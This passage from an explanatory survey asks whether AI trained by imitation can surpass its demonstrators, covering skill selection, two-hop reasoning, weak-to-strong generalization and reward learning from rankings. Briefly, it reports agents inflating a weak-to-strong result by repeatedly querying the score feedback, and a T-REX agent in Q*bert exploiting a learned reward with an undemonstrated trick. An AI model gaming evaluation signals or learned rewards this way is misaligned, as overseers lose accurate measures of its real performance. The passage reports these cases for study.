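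Averaging can nevertheless produce games that hardly any of the players could manage alone. Suppose each player blunders on one move in twenty, and their blunders rarely coincide. Each will finish a 38-move game without a blunder about one time in seven (0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.14). If they vote on every move, almost every game will be free of blunders, even though each chosen move is one that many of them would have played.

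The vote also removes rare good moves. Suppose a position has 35 legal moves, and only one player in a thousand would find a brilliant sacrifice. An imitator at a temperature of 1 will play the sacrifice one time in a thousand. At a temperature near zero it will almost never play it, because the most popular move must have at least a thirty-fifth of the votes, or about 3 per cent.

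## Combining the knowledge of different specialists

When most people share a misconception, a vote among them will produce the wrong answer. On specialised questions, though, the few people who know the answer often write much more about the subject than everyone else. A model that imitates people can benefit from this by answering each question as the people who usually write about its subject would. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call this skill selection. In a harder case, which they call skill generalisation, the model combines facts when no single demonstrator knew them all.

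### When specialists write about what they know

The ceiling argument assumes that the choice of who answers a question carries no information about the quality of the answer. Skill selection drops that assumption. Suppose two experts, *a* and *b*, wrote all the training text. Let *g*(*a* | *x*) be the share of the text on question *x* that *a* wrote, and let *r*ₐ(*x*) be the reward *a* can expect on that question. An imitator that matches the combined text and samples at a temperature of 1 can expect a reward of

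*g*(*a* | *x*) *r*ₐ(*x*) + *g*(*b* | *x*) *r*_b(*x*).

To beat *a* over a whole test, the imitator needs the average of *g*(*b* | *x*) [*r*_b(*x*) − *r*ₐ(*x*)] to be above zero. To beat *b*, it needs the same with the letters swapped. Adding the two requirements gives Abreu and colleagues' condition, where E is the average over the test questions:

E[(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*_b(*x*)) × (*g*(*a* | *x*) − *g*(*b* | *x*))] > 0.

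In words, each expert must on the whole have written more of the text where that expert is better.

On a test that is half law and half cryptography, a lawyer might get 90 per cent of the law questions and 30 per cent of the cryptography questions right, and a cryptographer the reverse, so each would score 60 per cent overall. The score of an AI trained to imitate their writing would depend on which of them wrote about which subject.

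| Share of each subject's text by its own specialist | Value of the condition | Imitator's score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 78% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 20% | −0.36 | 42% |

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the cryptographer also got 80 per cent of the law questions right, she would score 85 per cent overall. With the 80 per cent shares from the first row, the condition would still hold, at 0.21, but the imitator would score only 83 per cent. The lawyer's bad answers on cryptography would lower the score more than his good answers on law would raise it.

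A low temperature helps here too. If each expert always gives the same answer to the same question, the specialist's answer has a probability of 80 per cent. An imitator that always picks the most probable answer would then get 90 per cent right in both versions of the example.

### Experiments with simulated experts

Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas on an invented world, so that a model could not already know the answers. They took the structure of a database of real facts and had GPT-4o-mini replace the names with fictional ones. This produced a network of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, joined by 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Simulated experts each received some correct facts and some false ones, and wrote paragraphs about the entities. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs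 and asked it to complete each true fact.

In one experiment, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts but wrote about all of the facts equally. A model trained on 100 such experts got over 80 per cent of them right. The improvement again came from averaging out random mistakes, but at a temperature of 1 the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

For skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and varied how much each expert knew about each cluster. Each expert knew either 1 or 10 per cent of all the facts. The setting α controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. An expert who got a share *s* of a cluster right would write down a fact from it with probability α*s* + (1 − α). If an expert knew nothing about a cluster, they never wrote about it when α was 1, but when α was 0.8 they wrote about a fifth of its facts and got them all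 wrong.

With enough experts, the model reached near-perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge, and accuracy rose with α. The number of experts must be fairly large when each knows so little. If 100 experts each know a random 1 per cent of the facts, about 37 per cent of the facts are unknown to all of them (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 500 experts, that share falls below 1 per cent.

Abreu and colleagues present skill selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but their simulated experts made random errors. Suppose 100 experts each know a different 1 per cent of the facts perfectly and nothing else, and α is 0.8. For every expert who writes down a given fact correctly, about twenty get it wrong. The right answer can still be the most common if the twenty errors differ, but it would be outnumbered about twenty to one if they were all the same. The experiment is therefore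 good evidence for skill selection when people mostly keep quiet about what they don't know, and weaker evidence when they don't keep quiet.

### Joining facts that nobody held together

Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won. Neither alone can say which award the film's writer won. This is a two-hop question, because answering it takes two facts linked by an intermediate entity, here the writer. Two-hop questions are a simple test of skill generalisation.

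Abreu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a model to learn to answer two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts. A model could memorise every two-hop answer in its training data separately, or it could store the single facts once and learn a general procedure for chaining them. If two-hop examples outnumber single facts by enough to offset the complexity the procedure adds, chaining is the simpler solution. A learner biased towards simple solutions would then learn to chain, and could do so with facts from different experts.

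This experiment used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and each expert had one cluster of facts and no false beliefs. The training data included 80,000 two-hop facts that a single expert could have stated, and the test used about 65,000 that no single expert could have.

The model had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34 per cent of the test questions correctly. Always guessing the entity that most often goes with the second relation would get about 20 per cent right. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples, but each expert's knowledge contains a limited number of them. Rewording the paragraphs of single facts in several ways raised accuracy to 37 per cent, while rewording the two-hop examples made no difference.

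Accuracy passed 60 per cent when the model wrote down the intermediate entity before its answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into skill selection, since at least one expert knew each step. The model still learned to do this by imitation, with no reward.

By the simplicity argument, 80,000 examples should have been enough to favour chaining over memorising, since there were only 54,500 single facts, unless chaining is hard to learn. Later work on how language models store facts suggests that it often is. A transformer passes each word through its layers in order, using each layer once. To join two facts without writing out the intermediate step, it has to look up the first in the lower layers and then use the result to look up the second in the layers above.

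Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer on 40,000 artificial facts, 5 per cent of which never appeared in its two-hop training examples, which chain two facts together. The model later chained a new pair of facts correctly if the second fact had appeared in the two-hop examples, but did no better than chance if that fact had appeared only on its own. In those cases, the lower layers found the intermediate entity, but the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output, not to look anything up.

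Running one set of layers twice largely fixed this problem, because the model could then use the same stored fact at either step. Accuracy on the pairs that had failed rose to 97 per cent if the first fact had appeared in two-hop examples and 84 per cent if neither fact had. On sentences built from real facts, the figures were 79 and 66 per cent. So part of the difficulty comes from the usual design of the network rather than from imitation itself.

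Larger models have the same difficulty. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about who had married whom and where each spouse was born. The models learned the facts and did well on questions that combined two of them when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Forcing a model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second didn't help.

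Models could still combine two facts without writing out the steps if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or if the model had learned one of them in its original training. For example, after learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes name the language's creator. Accuracy on such questions averaged about 20 per cent. The model knew only about 65 per cent of the real facts the questions depended on, so it made the connection in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

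Different specialists usually write in different documents, which makes their knowledge harder for a model to combine. Balesni and colleagues suggest that models combine facts more easily when people have already recognised them as related and put them in the same document. If so, an imitator would be better at repeating known connections between fields than at making new ones, at least when it doesn't write out its steps.

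### A learner that brings knowledge of its own

An imitator may also have learned things that its current demonstrator doesn't know. Burns and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by further training a large pretrained model on labels produced by a smaller model, including the mistaken ones. This set-up stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are.

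The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels instead of the teacher's. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and the student scores 65 after training on the teacher's labels, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

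A student can beat its teacher only if it doesn't copy all of the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that, for one class of problems and under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. The two main limits are the teacher's quality and training for too long, which causes the student to fit the teacher's errors and lose its advantage.

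Results since then have been uneven. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the teacher and student are close in size, which is discouraging for the original purpose, where the gap may be very wide. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters judged which of two answers was better, and models 14 and 28 times its size learned from its judgements, with more weight on the confident ones. The larger models scored 56.6 per cent on average, against 53.9 per cent when trained on human judgements. But another language model did the scoring, and the small model had learned from human judgements.

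The largest improvement came from AI agents that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter teacher and a four-billion-parameter student to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97 per cent, which cost about $18,000.

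Several of the agents' methods use the student's own knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One scores each example by how well its label fits the student's internal representation of it and matches the labels of similar examples, then discards the lower-scoring half and trains the student on the rest. It recovered 75 per cent of the gap.

However, the 97 per cent figure overstates what imitation achieved. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap each submission had recovered. These scores gave them information about quality, which they could use to keep the methods that worked best. The methods also didn't always carry over to other tasks or models. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on other tasks. Both worked for checking mathematics, but only one worked for checking code, where the student's own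 judgement was weaker. A third method, tried on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

Even a student that recovered the whole gap might not have transcended its demonstrators, because its knowledge came from text that other people wrote, and those people are demonstrators too. Beating a weak teacher shows only that a few poor labels can bring out knowledge the student already had.

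### From wider knowledge to new results

Imitation can produce a model with broader knowledge than any one person. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that converses equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. This is easy in fields like these, where specialists write most of the text, but harder in subjects such as diet or back pain, which many confident amateurs also write about. A prompt that resembles a specialist's writing can help, because specialists wrote more of the text in that style.

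It is much less certain whether an imitator can combine its knowledge into new results. A two-hop question such as "Which award did the film's writer win?" specifies which facts to join, first the film's writer and then the writer's award. A researcher has to notice that two facts belong together before anyone has asked about them. Even the small invented world in the experiments contains about 1.5 billion pairs of facts, most of them unrelated.

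Xerography, the process behind photocopiers, is a good example. It relies on materials that conduct electricity when light falls on them, and on the tendency of powder to stick to a charged surface. Physicists knew both effects well before 1930, but Chester Carlson's patent on the process dates from 1942. A model could be asked how an office might copy a page without wet ink, but mentioning light and static electricity in the question would give away most of the invention.

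In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose a test of this kind, with Carlson's patent as one of the examples. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on English text published before 1931. If talkie could arrive at later inventions, it would have produced something its demonstrators had not. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompting a current model to ignore what it learned about later events doesn't reliably remove the knowledge, so such prompts can't replace this kind of training.

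Levine and colleagues have not reported a result on inventions, but they tested whether models trained on the old text could learn to program. The models saw a few example Python programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, a model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with scale and remained far below that of models trained on web text.

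A positive result on inventions would also need careful checking, because some later text got into talkie's training data. The model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, for example. Measuring how well such models predict later text is easier but less informative, because much of what is new in that text is news that reasoning could not have predicted. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that talkie's base version needs 41 per cent more information per character to encode text from after its cutoff than text from before it. For a version of Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is 2023, the figure is 42 per cent.

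Another historical model has come closer to scientific reasoning, but with reward training. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* started as a model trained on text from before 1900. Its developer then trained it further on physics and used reinforcement learning to improve its explanations of why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect. The prompts supply these observations, so the model doesn't have to find them. Because of the reward training, its answers can't show what imitation alone would have achieved. The same is true of the new mathematics that reward-trained models have produced.

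An optimist could argue that the remaining obstacles are practical. Imitators can combine facts from different people when they write out their steps, and a change to the network makes them much better at combining facts without written steps. Human writing also contains many examples of people applying an idea from one field in another, so a model could learn to imitate the search for connections as well as the facts. A system that proposed millions of combinations might then find good ones that specialists had missed.

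A sceptic would reply that joining two facts on request is a small part of discovery. Some advances, such as general relativity, needed a new explanation, not just a new link between existing statements. Most of the millions of proposed combinations would also be worthless, and choosing among them requires a way to tell good ideas from bad.

The experiments fit the sceptic's account somewhat better, because in every clear success the question specified what to combine. But the experiments used small models or short, artificial facts, and nobody has published a careful test of whether a large model trained only on text from before a discovery can make that discovery.

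## Whether predicting human text requires more than human ability

Language models learn from text that contains many things its writers could not have worked out. A chemist reports what happened in a flask, and a journalist reports who won an election. The writer only had to record the outcome, but a model learning to predict the next word has to anticipate it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that training on human text therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model is as capable as the people who wrote it.

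### Why the objective has no maximum at human level

Yudkowsky's first premise is that text records the results of processes its writers did not carry out in their heads while writing. One of his examples is a list whose entries each give the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A person can write "2021, 43, 47" by multiplying 43 by 47, but a model has to factor 2021 to predict the "43" that follows it, and factoring becomes extremely hard for large numbers.

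A paragraph that someone revised for a week is also hard to predict because the writer may have changed the first sentence after thinking of a better ending. The model has only one pass through its layers to predict each token, which is a word or a piece of one. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives the example of medical case histories. A doctor can write one after learning the diagnosis, while a model may have to predict the diagnosis from the symptoms.

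The second premise is that predicting such text perfectly requires a model of the process that produced it, or at least some other way to get the same results. The third is that training penalises every shortfall in prediction. Suppose the primes in the list all have three digits. There are 143 such primes, so a model that has learned this but cannot factor might give the correct first prime a probability of 1/143, for a penalty of about 5. A model that can factor has only two primes to choose between, so it can give the correct one a probability of 1/2, for a penalty of about 0.7. Training therefore favours factoring, even if nobody who contributed to the list could do it.

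Yudkowsky distinguishes an imitator, which only has to write something the person might have written, from a predictor, which has to give a high probability to what the person did write. For example, an imitator could produce a convincing list of products and their prime factors by picking pairs of primes and multiplying them. In behaviour cloning, developers train a model to predict and then use it to imitate, so the same model is a predictor during training and an imitator in use.

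The list of primes does not refute the argument that an imitator cannot beat its demonstrators. That argument compares the imitator with the demonstrators' records, and these records are perfect because each contributor chose the factors before writing the product. The ceiling is the quality of the records, which can be better than anything a person could produce from the preceding text alone. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an earlier post with a similar argument, gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, where the demonstrator is a chess program even if people posted the games online.

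Yudkowsky also claims that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if language models thought like people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post accepts that human text sets no ceiling but rejects this comparison. The commenter argues that brains also learn by predicting their inputs, and that predicting everything a person might observe, including the data from a particle collider, is just as hard in the limit. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) similarly describes people as predictors of their next sensation.

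Yudkowsky later endorsed a narrower reading of the argument, that human ability is not enough to do the training task perfectly. The commenter who proposed this reading added that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. On this reading, the argument shows that training on human text doesn't by itself limit a model to human ability, but it gives little indication of how capable a real model will become.

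### People against models at next-token prediction

People are worse at next-token prediction than even quite weak models. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on OpenWebText, a collection of text from web pages. In the first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses as they went through random passages, guessing each token before they saw it.

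| Predictor | Share of next tokens guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| People, on average | 29% |
| Seven people with about five hours' practice | 26–32% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 56% |

GPT-Neo-125M, a model 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, also outscored every player. Pooling people's guesses may not help much. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a study by Goldstein and colleagues in which 50 people together predicted 28 per cent of a podcast transcript correctly, and GPT-2 predicted 36 per cent.

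Some of the gap may come from how models divide text, which is unfamiliar to people. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. But this also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do, so the cause of the narrowing is unclear.

The second experiment estimated the probabilities people give to different tokens, because models learn to produce probabilities rather than single guesses. Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. Instead, 54 people saw passages with two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small, and chose from 11 options between 1 and 99 per cent for how likely each was to be the real one. If *h*(*x*) is the probability a person gives to token *x*, and *y* is the real token, then

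*h*(*y*) = 1 / [sum of *h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*) over all tokens *x*].

Suppose there were only three tokens, and a player thought one wrong token was half as likely as the right one and the other was a quarter as likely. The player's probability for the right token would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 per cent. Shlegeris and colleagues avoided asking about the whole vocabulary by using a small sample of alternatives and weighting each one according to how often GPT-2 small would generate it.

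People again did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is less reliable than the first because it depends on how well people state probabilities. Some players found the scoring confusing, and an overconfident player could understand a passage well and still get a poor score.

These experiments show that models can surpass people at predicting text, the task they are trained on, but GPT-2 still wrote much less coherently than people do. A predictor has to weigh every plausible continuation, including those that depend on obscure facts, while a writer needs only one that is good. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model could predict better than people and still be poor at planning, and that its advantage might come partly from storing more general knowledge.

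### What training can reach

The critical comment on Yudkowsky's post argues that a demanding objective reveals little about what a system will learn. Its example is a lottery, where a person would gain a lot by predicting the winning numbers but can't necessarily learn to do so. A real model has limited parameters and limited computation for each token, so training tends to use them where they reduce the prediction loss most.

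Training may give difficult inferences low priority. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires such an inference, and getting it right would reduce the penalty on that token by 5. The average penalty over all tokens would fall by 0.0005. That is 0.02 per cent of the average penalty of about 2.5 that Shlegeris and colleagues measured for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. A slight improvement at predicting common phrases could reduce the average more. Larger models trained for longer are better able to learn rare skills, but they may still be unable to learn some. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* concedes that a language model's design might prevent it from containing a good chess engine.

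Some text is also unpredictable however capable the model is. In a record of fair coin tosses, no predictor can get its average penalty below ln 2 (about 0.69) per toss, and giving heads and tails equal probability achieves this. Most experimental results are partly predictable. A model that understood chemistry might predict whether a reaction will work, but not the last digit of the measured yield.

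Human mistakes can be predictable too. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who makes fewer errors than the person she plays, but can tell which errors that person will make and reproduce them. The commenter replies that some errors are random, and that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the thinking behind it. A model that did this would learn the person's faulty reasoning.

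### Whether the ability appears in the output

A model may have learned to do a task better than the people it imitates without doing it better in the text it writes. For example, a pupil who forgets to carry the one might write 47 + 38 = 75. A model that has seen the pupil's earlier sums should predict 75, even if it can add correctly. Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't produce the right answer, because 75 is the most probable continuation.

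Prompting can help by changing what the model predicts. If the same sum appeared in an answer key, the most probable continuation would be 85. Similarly, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests asking a model to continue a game between two copies of Stockfish and playing whatever move it predicts. This would produce strong chess if the model had learned to predict such games well.

Prompting is less promising when the training text contains no good examples. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, so any training text that claims to contain a verified proof is mistaken or fictional. One commenter on that post thought that a future model given the heading for a thoroughly verified proof of the hypothesis might go on to write a valid one, but a model that predicts text well might instead write another false proof.

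Developers could also use light fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, to make a model give its own best answer. The weak-to-strong experiments support this to some extent, because stronger models trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed it by using their own knowledge. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, cites three papers in which models without reward training came close to reward-trained ones by using repeated sampling or voting. Byrnes cautions that these papers are outdated. They also compare models with other models, so they are evidence of unused ability but not of superhuman ability.

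Forecasting is a more direct test, since Yudkowsky includes news reports among the texts that are hard to predict. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), by May 2026 general-purpose models were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of all users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, but were still far behind its professional forecasters. Metaculus estimated that adding software designed for forecasting improved results as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. However, current general-purpose models have also had reward training, so these results don't show how much of their skill came from learning to predict text.

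### Byrnes on the limits of a frozen imitator

Byrnes thinks that imitation has a practical limit in reproducing learning over long periods. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of a deep Q-network, a reinforcement learning program, as it learns an Atari game from scratch over a million steps. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To reproduce the Q-network's learning, the transformer would have to imitate the effects of millions of changes to the Q-network's weights without changing its own.

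Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computation could do this, because it could consider every possible computer program, including the learning program itself. His argument is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's claim about the objective. But a real transformer can represent a much narrower range of processes, so he doubts that transformers can get close to the ideal in this case.

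Byrnes makes the same argument about people. He thinks a language model might imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He doesn't think it could imitate the learning itself, at least not well enough to then imitate someone spending years building a new field. He expects that human geniuses sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years would emerge with new sciences and philosophies. He doubts that language models with frozen weights could do so, even if they could process far more text at once. He believes that a model given a textbook on a radically unfamiliar field couldn't understand the field and build on it.

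Byrnes offers the textbook claim as an opinion, not an experimental result. One commenter suggested that a model's learning from the text in its context might approximate Bayesian learning, which adjusts the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. Byrnes replied that this works only if the model's set of possible hypotheses includes the right one, which he thinks would be far outside that set. Laskin and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence against him. They reported that a transformer trained on records of reinforcement learning could improve at new tasks with its weights frozen, though Byrnes hesitates to take that result at face value.

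A model might also get around the limit by studying new material, producing training data from what it learned, and training on that data. Byrnes leaves open whether this could work, but says the learning would then come from the code that repeatedly retrains the model, not from imitation. His argument therefore applies to a single frozen imitator, and he explicitly does not conclude that language models cannot reach superintelligence.

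In the later post, Byrnes argues that current language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, and that reward training makes a comparatively small but valuable change. To the extent that they rely on imitation, he expects them to be competent mainly where they can learn from human data and concepts. A commenter objected that mathematical discoveries often consist of one small new idea that rearranges familiar concepts, and that imitation already supplies those concepts. Byrnes accepted this for small enough steps but contrasted them with the new concepts mathematicians have built up over 200 years. He thinks mathematicians can understand the recent results from language models using ideas they already have.

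This concession may weaken Byrnes's position. Mathematicians also built those concepts gradually, and each step made sense to people who understood the previous ones. If a model can take small steps and its successor can learn from them, a long series of models might go much further than any one of them, though Byrnes would still be right that no frozen imitator had done it alone.

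## Learning from which demonstrations were better

Chess databases normally record who won each game, but behaviour cloning ignores these results. If a developer uses them, the imitator gets information about quality, which the fourth premise of the ceiling argument rules out. The imitator can then beat all its demonstrators by a wide margin, but its behaviour also depends on whether the results measure what the developer wants.

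### Asking for a high score

The simplest way to use results is to throw away the bad attempts and clone the rest. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, keep every attempt and label it instead:

1. They split each recorded attempt into steps, each with a situation, an action and a reward.
2. They label each step with its return-to-go, the total reward that the attempt collected from that step to the end.
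3. They train a transformer to predict each action from the recent labels, situations and actions.
4. In use, they enter a high return as the first label, and the model picks an action that typically came before such a return.
5. After each action they subtract the reward received from the label, and repeat.

Apart from the label, this is ordinary behaviour cloning.

One test was a simple game in which a player must pick up a key in the first room, cross a second room and open a door in the third. The reward comes only at the door. All the training data came from players that moved at random.

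| Success rate | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Cloning every attempt | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Cloning only the successful attempts | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |

The demonstrators had no skill, so the whole improvement came from knowing which attempts had worked. Labelling did no better than filtering here, but it can help when data are scarce, because bad attempts also show how a game works. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1 per cent of the available data, Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. Cloning all the attempts scored 138.9, and cloning only the best tenth scored 28.5. On another game, Qbert, asking Decision Transformer for a high score did no better than plain cloning.

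Outcome labels raise the ceiling from the best demonstrator's average to roughly the best attempt in the records. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the requested return up to about the highest return in the data, then drops sharply. Chen and colleagues report some success beyond that point on the game Seaquest, but their model's Seaquest score was only 2.5 on the same scale, so the data left much room for improvement.

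### Lucky mistakes and unfinished journeys

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a model does with unlimited data. If a user requests a return *g* in situation *s*, the model chooses action *a* with probability

β(*a* | *s*) × P(*g* | *s*, *a*) / P(*g* | *s*),

where β is the demonstrators' combined policy. The fraction measures how much more often *g* follows that action than it follows the demonstrators' actions in general. If chance plays almost no part in the task and the demonstrators sometimes achieved the best possible return, requesting that return gives a nearly optimal policy.

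The same request can lead to much worse results when payoffs depend on luck. In an example based on one of theirs, a safe button always pays 0.9, and a lottery button pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The demonstrators press each button half the time and average 0.5. Only the lottery pays 1, so a model asked for 1 always plays the lottery and averages 0.1, far less than the people it learned from.

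A request for 0.9 would solve this problem, but sometimes no request works. Suppose a good button gives a reward of 1 rather than 0 nine times in ten, and a bad button does so one time in ten, but the demonstrators press the bad one nine times in ten. The attempts that earned 1 are then split evenly between the two buttons (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). If a user requests 1, the model presses each button half the time and averages 0.5. That is better than the demonstrators' 0.18 but well below the 0.9 the good button averages.

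More data doesn't help, because the labels mix skill with luck. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) group attempts that differ only in luck and label each with its group's average return. This raised the result from 0.80 to 0.99 of the maximum on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048.

Labeling only whole attempts also wastes the good parts of failed ones. Suppose one driver finds the way from A to B but then takes a wrong turn, and another starts at B and reaches C. Together the records cover the route from A to C, but a model asked to make that trip has no single successful example to imitate. Combining parts of different attempts is called trajectory stitching, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the inability to do it as the central limitation of Decision Transformers.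 The problem grows quickly with the length of the task. If a task has ten decisions and the demonstrators get each one right one time in ten, only one attempt in ten billion will get them all right.

Methods based on dynamic programming can stitch, because they value each situation by what could follow from it. Reaching B counts as progress even if that driver then got lost. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that these methods did better than outcome conditioning on most of the data sets tested, especially in mazes where the recorded behaviour was highly random. Outcome conditioning did well on a small set of good but imperfect human demonstrations.

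### Knowing what counts as good

Another approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that this builds the demonstrator's mistakes into the goal. To do better than the demonstrator, the learner needs information beyond the demonstrations.

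In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire showed that it can be enough to know which features of behaviour are good. Their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed features, with unknown weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Let μᵢ(π) be the average amount of feature *i* that a policy π accumulates. The learner picks the policy that maximises

the smallest value, over all features *i*, of μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(demonstrator).

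The worst possible weighting puts all the weight on the feature that improved least, so this number is a guaranteed margin over the demonstrator. It can't be negative for the best policy, because copying the demonstrator exactly would give zero improvement on every feature.

For example, suppose a driver scores 0.6 for speed and 0.7 for keeping a safe distance. A policy that scores 0.8 and 0.75 is better by at least 0.05, whatever the true weights are. If every gain in speed lowers the distance score, the margin is zero, and the learner is guaranteed only to match the driver.

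Brown and colleagues note that someone has to design the features by hand and know whether each is good or bad. The guarantee also covers only those features, so if passengers care about comfort and nobody listed it, the new policy could improve on both speed and distance and still be worse overall.

### Learning a reward from rankings

Brown and colleagues' own method, T-REX, needs only a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network gives each situation a reward, and the rewards in a clip of play add up to a total. If two clips have totals *A* and *B*, the network's probability that the first came from the higher-ranked demonstration is

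exp(*A*) / [exp(*A*) + exp(*B*)].

If the network's rewards total 3 for one demonstration and 2 for another, the predicted probability that the first is better is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the ranking. A separate program then learns to play by reinforcement learning, using the network's rewards instead of the game score.

The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they ranked 12 demonstrations from partly trained programs and hid the on-screen score from the reward network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. The table compares T-REX with a form of behaviour cloning on six of the games.

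| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

These gains are over weak demonstrators. When human novices gave the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games. T-REX can also beat its demonstrator when some of the rankings are wrong. Paid workers who compared pairs of demonstrations by programs were right 63 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX trained on their rankings still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

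A program that pursues an inferred goal can go wrong. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a decisive win or loss. In Hero, the program scored nothing, although its best demonstration had scored over 13,000. In Q*bert, it earned a huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. This was partly luck, because the learned reward for that game tracked the true score poorly. Without a true score to check against, a developer would have to watch the program to judge whether a new behaviour was a discovery or an error.

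D-REX, the method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), produces the rankings without anyone having to judge the demonstrations. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the less noisy versions higher. The rest works as in T-REX. The method depends on noise making performance worse, so the learned reward could also favour harmless habits that noise disrupts. For instance, if a demonstrator always walked in a straight line, the reward might favour straight lines whether or not they helped with the task.

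### How little information is enough

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to learn with even less information about quality, using unlabelled records from several demonstrators of unknown skill. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy and the same bad policy in different proportions. Their method learns to predict which demonstrator an action came from, uses the differences between demonstrators to sort actions into two kinds, and estimates each demonstrator's share of the good kind. Reinforcement learning then maximises the resulting score.

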